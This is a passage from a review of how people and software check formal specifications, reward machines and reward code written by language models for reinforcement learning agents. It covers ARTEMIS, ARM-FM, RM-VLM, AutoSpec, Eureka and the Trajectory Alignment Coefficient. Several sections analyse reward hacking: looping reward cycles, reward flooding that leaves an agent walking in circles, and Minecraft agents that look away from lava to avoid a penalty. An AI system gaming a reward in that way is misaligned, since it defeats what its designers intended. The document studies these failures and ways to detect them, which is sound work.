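3. **Balanced questions.** ARTEMIS looks for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates allow. Whether the user accepts or rejects it, about half of the candidates drop out. Choosing among nine readings of the pullup phrase takes three traces in the paper's example, whereas comparing candidates in pairs could take eight.

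Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements: 121 for a medical ventilator, 46 for robots working with people in the nuclear industry, 15 for aircraft control, 22 for an indoor positioning system, and 14 from fields such as driving and electronics. With ten attempts per requirement, ARTEMIS produced at least one acceptable formula 1.57 times as often as the best alternative using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. The structured English probably accounts for much of this advantage. Quansah and Bonnah's system also writes restricted English first, and its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7% when they removed this step. SynthTL couldn't split 101 of the requirements, because their formulas have no separate part that corresponds to a phrase such as "while in standby".

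To measure effort, the researchers compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk, an older system that shows traces for whole formulas. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. The largest reduction for a single requirement was 10.83-fold, but the average was only 1.74-fold. The method helped more when a requirement had many possible readings, with an average reduction of 2.52-fold for requirements with more than ten.

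A program accepted or rejected each of these traces according to an expert's formula, so every answer was right. Human users would make mistakes, and a single mistake can eliminate the correct formula. In the first LTL study by Greenman and colleagues, researchers misjudged about 3% of traces. At that rate, a user would get 11 traces in a row right about 72% of the time. At the 27% error rate of the textbook beginners in the later study, that would drop to 3%. ARTEMIS's traces average about three steps and three signals, so people may do better on them, but nobody has measured this.

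The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates. Without them, 14% of the requirements would have had no acceptable candidate, even after 1,000 attempts by the language model. In normal use this would be a serious problem, because the questions only distinguish between candidates. Each answer leaves at least one candidate, so ARTEMIS would choose a formula even if all of them were wrong.

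### How well people understand structured English

Engineers who use structured English often read the sentences directly. In *Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024) tested independent readers on HanforPL, a structured English similar in purpose to FRETish. Participants read a sentence and decided whether a timing diagram satisfied it. In the first experiment, 36 people, mostly from industry, answered 68 questions. Those who had never used HanforPL were right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those with some training were right 79% of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not significant.

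The first experiment's questions concentrated on edge cases. In a second experiment with 163 people, mostly students, those who read the original wording scored 86% on common cases and 72% on the harder questions from the first experiment. So structured English seems fairly readable in common cases, though readers still got about one answer in seven wrong.

Some errors came from reading everyday meanings into formal sentences. "If R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" allows S to hold at the same time as R, but in the first experiment only 47% accepted a diagram showing this. "Once R becomes satisfied" does not cover cases where R is true from the start, and at most 17% answered those questions correctly. Experience with formal logic helped much more in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.65) than in the second (about 0.25).

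Henkel and colleagues also tried clearer wording, which raised the overall score from 76% to 80%. The gains were uneven because the new wording introduced other ambiguities. In a rule requiring S to hold for a certain time after R has held for a certain time, they replaced "afterwards" with "immediately". Correct answers to one question about this rule rose from 16% to 83%, but correct answers to another fell from 86% to 61%, apparently because some people took "immediately" to mean as soon as R begins.

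## Reward machines and subgoal graphs written or revised by machines

Most reward machines are short. The one that GPT-4o wrote for DoorKey has four states and eight transitions, four of which only mean "otherwise, stay here". A reader can follow it from the start of the task to the end, so it should be easier to check than a long formula. Creus Castanyer and colleagues make this argument for ARM-FM, in which one language model drafts a reward machine and another criticises it. They also list the tasks in which a person had to correct the models, which few other papers do.

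### What ARM-FM gives a person to read

For each task, ARM-FM produces three things:

- **The reward machine**, with its states, transitions and rewards.
- **The labelling functions**, a short piece of Python for each event that can trigger a transition.
- **An instruction for each state**, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent receives this instruction as a list of numbers along with its view of the environment. Similar instructions give similar numbers, which helps the agent reuse a skill from one task in another.

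An error in any of the three can change what the agent learns, so a full check has to cover them all. Agents trained on ARM-FM's output solved three hard grid-world tasks on which every comparison method failed.

### Where people stepped in

| Tasks | Correction by a person? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, all sizes | No | A person confirmed that the machine was correct after three rounds between the models |
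| UnlockPickup | Yes | The machine had no transition for an agent that drops the key after picking it up |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | No | The models' own rounds were enough |
| KeyCorridor | Yes | The machine gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Craftium, a Minecraft-like world | No | The model already knew the order of materials: wood, stone, iron, diamond |
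| XLand-MiniGrid, 1,000 tasks | No | Another language model judged whether the machines were correct |
| Meta-World, robot-arm tasks | Yes | Agents grasped the object but didn't move it to its destination, and a person changed the sizes of the rewards |

Only one of the three corrections, the one for the dropped key, concerned an event missing from the reward machine. The other two concerned how easily an agent could learn. A reward machine with too few intermediate rewards can still describe the right task. In Meta-World, the agents were stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves, and the person rescaled some rewards without changing the events.

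The Meta-World problem was noticed because agents were already training badly, so it isn't evidence that reading a reward machine reveals such faults before training. The table doesn't show whether the other two corrections came before or after training. The critic model also missed the dropped key, although its checklist includes missing edge cases.

The researchers themselves appear to have done the checking, since they describe the Meta-World events as ones "which we assessed appropriate". They knew the formal language and the environments, and they could watch the agents train. Most users would have none of these advantages. The researchers didn't measure what share of errors the checking caught. The table lists only errors that someone noticed, so "no correction" could mean that the machine was right or that nobody saw its errors.

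Several open models wrote the 1,000 XLand machines, and a Qwen model scored the reward machines and the labelling code. No person checked either. Larger models did better, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid reward machines than correct labelling code. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no comparison between the Qwen model's scores and a person's, so its error rate as a judge is unknown.

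### The dropped key in numbers

The paper's list of corrections calls the task with the dropped key UnlockPickup, but the machine with the added transition appears under the name UnlockToUnlock. Slightly simplified, it begins like this:

```
u0:  got key      -> u1, reward  0.1
u1:  opened door  -> u2, reward  0.2
u1:  lost key     -> u0, reward -0.1
```

The first draft lacked a line like the third. Without it, an agent that picks up the key and drops it stays in u1, where it is instructed to open the door but can't without the key. This might slow learning, but it doesn't let the agent collect extra reward, because the machine gives 0.1 for the first pickup and nothing for a second.

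Half a correction would be worse than none. Suppose the person adds the transition back to u0 but forgets the penalty. Each pickup then pays 0.1 and each drop is free, so an agent can collect reward indefinitely without going near the door. This is the total after 50 rounds of picking up the key and dropping it:

| Version of the machine | Total reward |
|---|---|
| No transition for dropping the key | 0.1 |
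| Transition back to u0, no penalty | 5 |
| Transition back to u0, penalty of 0.1 | 0 |

If the reward for finishing the task is 1, the second version gives five times as much for never finishing it. Discounting reduces that total, but at ARM-FM's discount factor of 0.99, with a pickup or a drop at every step, the 50 rounds are still worth about 3.2.

A reader could easily overlook the missing penalty, because ARM-FM lists transitions and rewards separately and omits rewards of zero. The list of transitions would look complete, and the only sign of the error would be a missing line in the list of rewards.

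### A program can find loops that pay

Creus Castanyer and colleagues rule this out with a general condition that a reward machine must have no "positive reward cycles", meaning that the rewards along any route from a state back to itself must add up to zero or less. They also require the final reward to be larger than anything an agent can collect without finishing. They sketch a proof that, under these two conditions, the best policy for the reward machine is also best for the original task, in which only reaching the goal earns a reward.

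Software can check the first condition without the instruction or the environment by listing every loop in the machine's graph and adding up each loop's rewards. For larger graphs, standard shortest-path algorithms can find a loop with a positive total reward without listing them all. Reward code seldom contains an explicit graph, so it is harder to check this way.

The check can wrongly flag a loop that the environment makes impossible. It also misses any error that doesn't create a loop, so it would pass the key-and-door machine that has lost its rule about order.

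The paper reports that all of its machines meet the condition. The Meta-World machine, as printed in the appendix, does not:

```
u0:  gripper near object  -> u1, reward  0.2
u1:  object grasped       -> u2, reward  0.4
u2:  grasp lost           -> u0, reward -0.4
```

An agent that approaches the object, grasps it and lets go returns to u0 with a net reward of 0.2. Repeating this eight times yields 1.6, more than the 1.5 for completing the task. The loop yields a net reward because letting go sends the machine back two states but cancels the reward for only one. Sending it back to u1 instead would fix this. The agents don't seem to have exploited the loop, since in most of the tasks they succeeded more often with this machine than without it. Still, a person had adjusted the machine's rewards by hand, and adding up three numbers would have exposed the problem.

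Other machines in the appendix have faults too. The KeyCorridor machine has no transition for a dropped key, the same omission that a person corrected in another task. In the Craftium machine, the rewards for stone, iron and diamond are assigned to transitions that don't exist, so only wood would earn a reward. The trained agent did learn to mine diamonds, so the printed machine may be a bad copy of the one the researchers used. Even so, people who know the format well published it with errors that a program could have caught by matching each reward to a transition.

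### Names that promise more than the code does

The labelling functions need a separate check, because their code may not do what their names suggest. UnlockToUnlock has an event called *entered_goal_room*, but its code only tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid, which a code comment describes as an "example check". The event would be wrong if a layout put the goal room anywhere else. In KeyCorridor, *opened_red_door* is true only while the agent stands in the open doorway, so opening the door is not enough to make it true.

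Some faults appear only when a reader compares the code with the reward machine. In UnlockToUnlock, the machine ends with a reward of 0.3 when the agent enters the goal room and with a reward of 1 when it picks up a ball. If the ball is inside the goal room, the agent will normally enter the room first, which ends the machine before it can give the larger reward. The environment's own reward for completing the task may make up for this.

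### RM-VLM: accurate machines

Labelling code of this kind needs the simulator's internal data, but a robot in a real kitchen has only its cameras. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the code with a vision-language model, which answers text questions about images, such as "Is the drawer open?"

The experiments covered 12 tasks in three environments: a grid world, a robot arm at a table, and a 3D room with objects to collect. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, first wrote the propositions for each environment and then a reward machine for each task. In ten runs per task, 114 of the 120 machines were trace-equivalent to an expert's, meaning here that they accept the same sequences of labels, up to 15 steps long. The other six were malformed; in some, two transitions could apply at once. Software can detect such faults, so by this test none of the 120 was a mistranslation that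 looked valid.

Brunello and colleagues tested the same model on first-order logic, where it did worse, even when scored against corrected references. The model probably did better on reward machines because the tasks were few and clearly worded, and because the prompts gave a lot of help. The prompts include physical facts, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. Some of the advice comes close to describing the answer. For the 3D room, one prompt includes an instruction to reject every wrong pickup when a task has a strict order. A user with a new environment would have to write such a prompt first.

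The test compares which sequences the machines accept, but not every reward they give along the way. When the model invented its own propositions, Parac and colleagues used the same model to translate them into the expert's, so a translation error could affect the result.

The prompt also instructs the model to split a task into independent parts and write a small machine for each, which a program then combines. When Parac and colleagues asked for a single machine instead, only 87 of 120 were right, even though the model now had the expert's propositions. It failed all 30 attempts at three tasks whose parts can come in more than one order, such as opening a drawer and a window. The paper doesn't report how many of these failed machines were malformed. SynthTL's results also suggest that language models are better at writing the pieces than at combining them.

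Earlier models made errors that were much harder to see. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), Li, Klassen and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for reward machines for four grid-world tasks, five times each, and checked the answers by hand. o3 got every answer right. GPT-4o got three tasks right every time but failed all five attempts at the fourth, which was to visit six objects in a fixed order of colours. The intended machine for that task has 10 states and 18 transitions, and each of GPT-4o's attempts was wrong by a single transition. Gemma got the same task right in all ten of Parac and colleagues' runs.

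### RM-VLM: inaccurate labels

Parac and colleagues trained their agents on the expert-written machines, not the generated ones. Their success rates therefore say nothing about the effect of translation errors, but they do isolate the effect of bad labels. In the grid world, the vision-language model's labels were 99.6% accurate. For the robot arm, accuracy varied widely:

| Proposition | Accuracy of the model's labels | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
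|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |

The model did worse for the window than a program that always answers "no". During training and testing, the robot used a smaller network trained to copy the model's labels, which was about as accurate for the window.

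One task was to close the drawer and the window and then lock both. The trained robot succeeded in 53% of episodes with the model's labels and 97% with true labels. Both cases used the same expert-written reward machine, so rereading it would not have revealed the problem.

How much harm bad labels do also depends on the learning algorithm. With a different algorithm and the same labels, the robot closed and locked everything in 92% of episodes, though it did worse on two tasks involving the cube. A person inspecting the labels could therefore tell that they were poor, but not how much harm they would do.

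The propositions are also incomplete. One of them is "the window is fully open", but none means "the window is closed". The machine can therefore express closing only as "not fully open", which a half-open window satisfies. The 97% may include windows that the robot left ajar.

Small labelling errors matter because their effects can last. If a false label moves a reward machine to the next state, the machine usually stays there after the labels are correct again. Parac and colleagues measured this in the grid world by flipping each label with a probability of 2%. With five labels per step, about one step in ten contains an error. When the agent treated every label as correct in the six-object task, the machine ended up in a wrong state in 46% of episodes, and the agent succeeded in only 55%.

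They address this by tracking a probability for each state of the machine, using the known error rates of the labels and facts about the environment. For example, every object in the grid world has both a colour and a shape, so a label of "red" without a shape may be wrong. In their worked example, the system calculates a 94% probability that the agent has not reached a red object when it receives only that label. If the labels are "red" and "circle", it calculates an 84% probability that the agent has reached one. This method raised success from 55% to 79% in the noisy six-object task, and from 59% to 98% in the robot task of opening both the drawer and the window.

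The method needs measured error rates, so someone has to supply correct labels for a sample of images. That sample would also make a good human check, because a person can tell from a picture whether a window is open without knowing formal logic. At 59% accuracy, about 40 of every 100 pictures would have wrong labels, which would be hard to overlook.

Li and colleagues learned the labelling function from examples. They recorded 350 runs of a simulated robot with drawers and boxes and labelled them with a handwritten program, though they suggest that people could supply the labels instead. The agent then trained on rewards computed from the learned labels, and its true performance rose along with its estimated reward. A comparison system learned to predict the reward for each whole task without using propositions. Agents trained on it earned high predicted rewards but achieved almost nothing.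 Learning the propositions separately made the reward more reliable, but Li and colleagues warn that ambiguous propositions are still a risk.

### AutoSpec: changing a specification during training

A person who approves a specification normally expects the agent to train on that version. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe AutoSpec, which changes a specification when an agent fails to learn from it. The user supplies the original in SpectRL, a small formal language with four constructions: *achieve* something, do it while *ensuring* something else, do one thing and then another (written with a semicolon), and do one thing *or* another. The key-and-door task could be

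```
(achieve key; achieve door) ensuring not lava
```

Software turns this into a graph of subgoals, *start* → *key* → *door*. Each node stands for a region, which is a set of environment states. Each arrow has its own set of states, which the agent must stay within on the way to the next node. A plain subgoal graph has no place for the ban on lava, but here it is part of both arrows. The agent learns a separate policy for each arrow.

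If a policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec records some of its runs and tries four kinds of change in turn. It keeps the first one that lifts success above the threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues built a small test for each kind of failure:

| Change | How AutoSpec makes it | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | Keep only the part around states that successful runs reached | 15% to 85% |
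| Enlarge the area to avoid | Add the area where failed runs ended | 30% to 75% |
| Add a waypoint | Place it around the midpoints of successful runs | 20% to 90% |
| Shrink the region an arrow starts from | Separate the states that led to success from those that led to failure | 40% to 80% |
| Add a detour | Go through another node that is already in the graph | 0% to some success |

The first two rows count as one kind of change. In the first test, the target region included a blocked room that the agent could enter but not leave. AutoSpec removed that room from the target. In the fourth test, the bad states were in the area where the agent started. An agent can't choose where it starts, so some of that gain may come from no longer counting starts that were bound to fail.

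The tests were designed to suit AutoSpec, but it also helped in a harder one, set in grids of 100 rooms with random walls and goals. Success there rose from about 20% to 60%, while training time grew from about 240 to 390 seconds. But AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learning algorithm that spread its effort across the whole graph, the agent never reached three of the subgoals, so AutoSpec could not help.

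### What survives of an earlier approval

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. This holds even for runs that take the detour, because the agent must still reach the original target and stay within the states that the original arrow allowed.

If no behaviour satisfies the original while violating what the user wanted, the same is true of any refined version that allows only some of those behaviours. A person who correctly approved the original therefore doesn't have to check the refined version for new loopholes. ARM-FM has no such guarantee, so a person who edits one of its machines has to check it again, as the forgotten penalty shows.

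The guarantee is especially useful because few people could read what AutoSpec produces. It draws the new regions using convex hulls, the smallest shapes without dents that enclose a set of points, and flat boundaries between good and bad states. In the grid worlds, each state is four numbers, so the regions are four-dimensional. AutoSpec draws them without the user's involvement, and a node may keep its name while its meaning changes.

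But the guarantee works in only one direction, so AutoSpec can rule out behaviour that the user wanted to allow. Someone who approved "reach any part of the room" may get an agent that has learned to reach only one corner. Formally, even a specification that no run can satisfy is a refinement of every other specification, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. AutoSpec avoids this extreme by testing whether the agent succeeds.

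The guarantee also covers only runs that satisfy the refined specification. At a success rate of 60%, the other 40% of runs fail to satisfy it, and some of those may cross the lava.

If the original was wrong, the refined version can be worse. The SpectRL version of the key task has the same flaw as the faulty formula `F (key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava`: it lets the agent open the door before fetching the key. Suppose the door is on the way to the key and the agent often fails to get that far. All of its successful runs open the door first, so the door is probably open at the midpoint of each one. A waypoint built from these midpoints would require the agent to open the door before it has the key. The refined specification would satisfy the theorem and forbid the only order that the user wanted. The correct original prevents this by keeping the door shut on the first arrow:

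```
((achieve key ensuring not door); achieve door) ensuring not lava
```

AutoSpec also revises a specification only when the agent falls short of the threshold, so it may leave in place a mistranslation that makes the task easier. If a mistranslation makes the task too strict, for example by banning the only safe route, AutoSpec can't lift the ban, because any behavior that satisfies the revised specification must also satisfy the original. The agent will keep failing, which at least gives the person who approved the specification a reason to reread it.

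## Reward functions written as code, and practitioners who had to choose between them

Reward machines give fixed rewards when certain events happen. Reward code can compute a reward from anything the simulator records, so it can give a robot slightly more reward for every millimetre its hand moves towards a cup. This makes it useful for physical tasks, but a reader checking the code has to work out how much reward an agent could collect over hundreds of steps.

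### Eureka: train first, check afterwards

Many current systems follow the pattern of Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built around GPT-4. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, minus any reward code. The system then works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each returns a total reward and the separate terms that make it up.
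2. Eureka trains an agent on each function that runs. A separate measure that people wrote in advance, such as the success rate, scores the trained agents.
3. Eureka keeps the best function and summarises its training in text, listing the score and the value of every term at several points.
4. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revisions of the best function. It may change a number, change the formula for a term, or add a term.

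The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so one task could need 400 training runs. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated robot tasks. On nine of those tasks, the average score fell by 28.6% when the researchers gave GPT-4 only the overall score, without the summary of the terms.

Nobody has to read the reward code. Running it exposes crashes, and training an agent on it exposes most other faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task in which all eight generated functions passed the code check, but the agents trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time.

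Eureka therefore depends on the measure that scores the agents. To write that measure, someone must already have expressed the task formally, usually in a form that gives too little feedback to learn from. If the measure is wrong, Eureka will search for code that does well on the wrong task.

### A penalty that shrinks as the fault gets worse

Ma and colleagues print one of Eureka's reward functions, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which paid the hand for staying away. A later version corrected this and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Simplified, the new part reads:

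```python
penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0
total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
```

This looks right. The code applies the penalty only above a speed limit and subtracts it from the total. But the minus sign inside `exp` makes the penalty smaller as the speed rises:

| Speed of the object | Amount subtracted at each step |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 |
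| 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 2.0 | 0.0001 |

The agent's penalty is 0.12 per step when an object spins slightly too fast, but almost zero when it spins four times faster than the limit. Once the object is over the limit, the agent can reduce the penalty by spinning it faster. Writing `1 - exp(...)` would have made the penalty grow with speed.

The mistake may have done little harm, because the other two terms are larger and an object that keeps spinning can't stay at the target orientation. For the same reason, training might not reveal it. A reader would have to put numbers into the formula to notice, because the term's name and its place in the total both suggest that it works.

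### A critic that reads the code first

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, added a review before training. Their system plays Minecraft and uses GPT-4 in three roles. A designer explains its reasoning in comments and then writes the reward code. A critic checks whether the code matches the comments, follows the required format and accounts for the facts of the game. It can send the code back up to three times. After training, an analyst reads records of failed runs and suggests changes.

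The critic can catch errors that don't crash the program. In the paper's example, the code looks for "magma" when the game calls the block "lava". The code runs, but it never applies the penalty for lava.

In a task where the agent had to find diamonds underground, the success rates were:

| Roles in use | Success |
|---|---|
| Designer only | 35.1% |
| Designer and critic | 40.5% |
| Designer and analyst | 43.1% |
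| All three | 45.2% |

The critic added 5.4 points on its own, but only 2.1 when used with the analyst. These rates have no reported margins of error, so the smaller gain may be due to chance.

Some faults appeared only in the agent's behaviour. The first reward function rewarded the agent for moving, so the agent went back and forth. After agents died in lava, the designer added a penalty for keeping lava in view. The agents then looked up or down so that the lava left the screen, and stopped exploring. A third version restricted where they could look.

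The critic had reviewed the code each time, but it mainly compares the code with the designer's explanation, so code that correctly implements a bad idea can pass. Keeping lava out of view sounds like a reasonable way to avoid lava, and a human reviewer might have approved the idea too.

### How generated reward code fails

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures of reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. Two kinds were common and a third was rare:

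- **Reward flooding.** Small payments at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing the task.
- **Misuse of the interface.** The code confuses the numbers that stand for actions, for example, or reads information that the simulator doesn't provide.
- **Weak shaping.** The intermediate rewards are too small to help the agent learn.

Weak shaping mainly slows learning, but flooding changes the task. In the larger version of DoorKey, one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, which looks harmless in the code. If reaching the goal earns 1, 50 forward steps earn the same amount, and the agent can keep walking. An endless walk is worth up to 2 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used. The trained agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

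This table shows success rates for five of the grid-world tasks, averaged over ten training runs. Each run with generated code used a different reward function.

| Task | No added reward | One attempt by the model | After up to three revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, small | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, large | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
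| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In three of the five tasks, the model's first attempt left the agent worse off on average than no added reward at all.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on the large DoorKey task using five generated reward functions, with five random seeds for each. The choice of function explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success (confidence interval 66% to 100%). The differences that made some functions better than others were therefore in the code before training began, although a reader might not have recognised them.

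The table shows large gains after revision, but the model also received a list of common mistakes when it revised its code. When Wang and colleagues later put such a list and a full description of the interface into the first prompt, first attempts improved a lot. Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% on the large DoorKey task and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and none of the three models they tested misused the interface. Revision still raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

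The system also has an automatic alarm for flooding, which goes off when the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of runs succeed. The alarm needs a separate signal that the task is done. Simulated running and hopping tasks have no such signal, so the system recorded a success rate of zero. The alarm went off in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms. The alarm may also have done harm on KeyCorridor, where switching it off raised success from 71% to 100%, though each figure comes from only three training runs.

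### Thirty experts and four numbers

People find reward functions hard to get right too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 experts design reward functions. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, and the others were master's students and advanced undergraduates who had studied or used reinforcement learning.

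The task was a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct function gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties.

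Participants had an hour and earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. They had to train at least three agents and tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted function and compared it with the best policy for the correct reward, across all 12 possible placements of food and water.

Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) submitted a reward function that failed this test. 83% of the functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when the two were in opposite corners. Each new agent trained with one random placement of food and water, so a participant could watch an agent succeed in an easy layout and submit a reward function that fails in a hard one.

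One participant explained that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and submitted these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though its ranking of situations seems sensible. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the grid that most participants used. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food for nine steps at 0.3 each, eats for about ten steps at 1 each, then gets thirsty and walks back for nine steps at −1 each. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If the agent stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the other, when it is briefly thirsty, for an average of 0.17 per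 step. Most trips earn less than the lucky one, because the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again.

Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by ranking how good each situation is. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, and knowing this didn't always help. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would collect it at the water. But the same participant submitted a function that gave a reward of 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

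Training an agent is also an unreliable test of a reward function. The result depends on the learning algorithm, so a bad result doesn't prove that the function describes the wrong task. In one comparison, the same reward function, made up of four numbers, led to a total of 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another. Of the 22 experts who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

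### A score for agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training on the reward function in question. A person ranks several recorded runs from best to worst. Software computes the total reward that the function would give each run, which produces a second ranking. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two agree:

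```
coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))
```

P is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula, known in statistics as Kendall's tau-b, gives 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

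Take the reward function that pays 0.02 per forward step, and assume that reaching the goal pays 1. A person ranks three runs, and for simplicity the totals ignore discounting:

| Run | Person's rank | Total with the step bonus | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reaches the goal in 20 forward steps | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| B: takes 10 forward steps, picks up the key and stops | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C: walks in circles for 150 forward steps | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

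With the bonus, the reward function ranks A above B, as the person does, but it ranks C above both. So P is 1, Q is 2, and the coefficient is (1 − 2) / √(3 × 3), or −0.33. Without the bonus, it ranks A above B and C, as the person does, but B and C tie. Now P is 2, Q is 0 and X is 1, which gives 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. The low score for the first version is a clear warning. The second version describes the right task but scores below 1 because it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure.

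The coefficient can also reveal a bad trade-off. In an example from the paper, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten still earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car despite the large crash penalty, while most people would rank the parked car higher. Five of the six pairs in this example match a sensible person's ranking, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

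Two versions of a reward function that differ only in potential-based shaping or scale have the same coefficient, provided the runs in each pair start under the same conditions.

Like a test on sample traces, the coefficient misses any error that the chosen runs don't expose. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample, and produced theirs with agents partly trained on different reward functions. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs were close to those based on 1,200, though a larger game would probably need more runs.

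CARD, a system that writes reward functions, has a similar automatic check. It keeps runs from earlier rounds and tests whether a new reward function ranks the successful runs above the failed ones.

### Practitioners with and without the score

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning. The participants learned the rules of Hungry Thirsty and watched videos of 12 runs that a domain expert had supposedly ranked. They then compared reward functions two at a time and tried to pick the one that better matched the expert's ranking. Every participant did this under three conditions. A choice counted as right if agents trained on the chosen function did better in the game.

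| What participants saw | Right choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Also the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The abstract reports that the success rate rose by 41%, workload fell 1.5-fold and 82% of users preferred the coefficient. The 41% is a relative increase, and the absolute gain was 28 to 30 percentage points. The rounded averages in the table give slightly larger changes, of 43% to 46% for success and 1.6- to 1.7-fold for workload. The 82% are the nine people who found the information in one of the two coefficient conditions the most useful. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

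The 65% is the most useful of these figures for judging unaided inspection. Guessing would give 50%, and six of the 11 did no better than that, even though they were practitioners and each function had only four numbers. Participants also had the ranking and the videos in every condition, so they could have added up the rewards for each run by hand. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

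The 93% and 95% are weaker evidence of people's understanding. The "expert" ranking was based on the game's measure of success, which also determined which choice was right. A participant who picked the function with the higher coefficient would have done well without reading either. In practice, a person would have to supply the ranking, which takes time that the study didn't count, and they might make mistakes. Participants always compared two functions, so the study can't show how often they would have rejected a single wrong one.

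Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners a harder task: tuning the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. Participants saw 15 pairs of landings, and one of the researchers had picked the better landing in each pair. After every change of weights, all participants saw the total reward for each landing, and six also saw the coefficient.

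Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but the groups were very small. The group without the coefficient had five people and a standard error of 20 points, which is possible with a 20% average only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If a second person's weights had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

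The control group had the information to compute the coefficient, since it could see which landing in each pair earned more, but having the 15 comparisons summed up in a single number still seems to have helped. Participants with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, though they adjusted the weights nearly as often, an average of 44 times compared with 50. Even with the coefficient, more than a third of the landings missed the pad.

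### When the measure of success is wrong

Eureka and its successors keep whichever reward function scores best, so an error in the scoring can persist through every round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such systems. Two of the researchers then watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so in a natural way.

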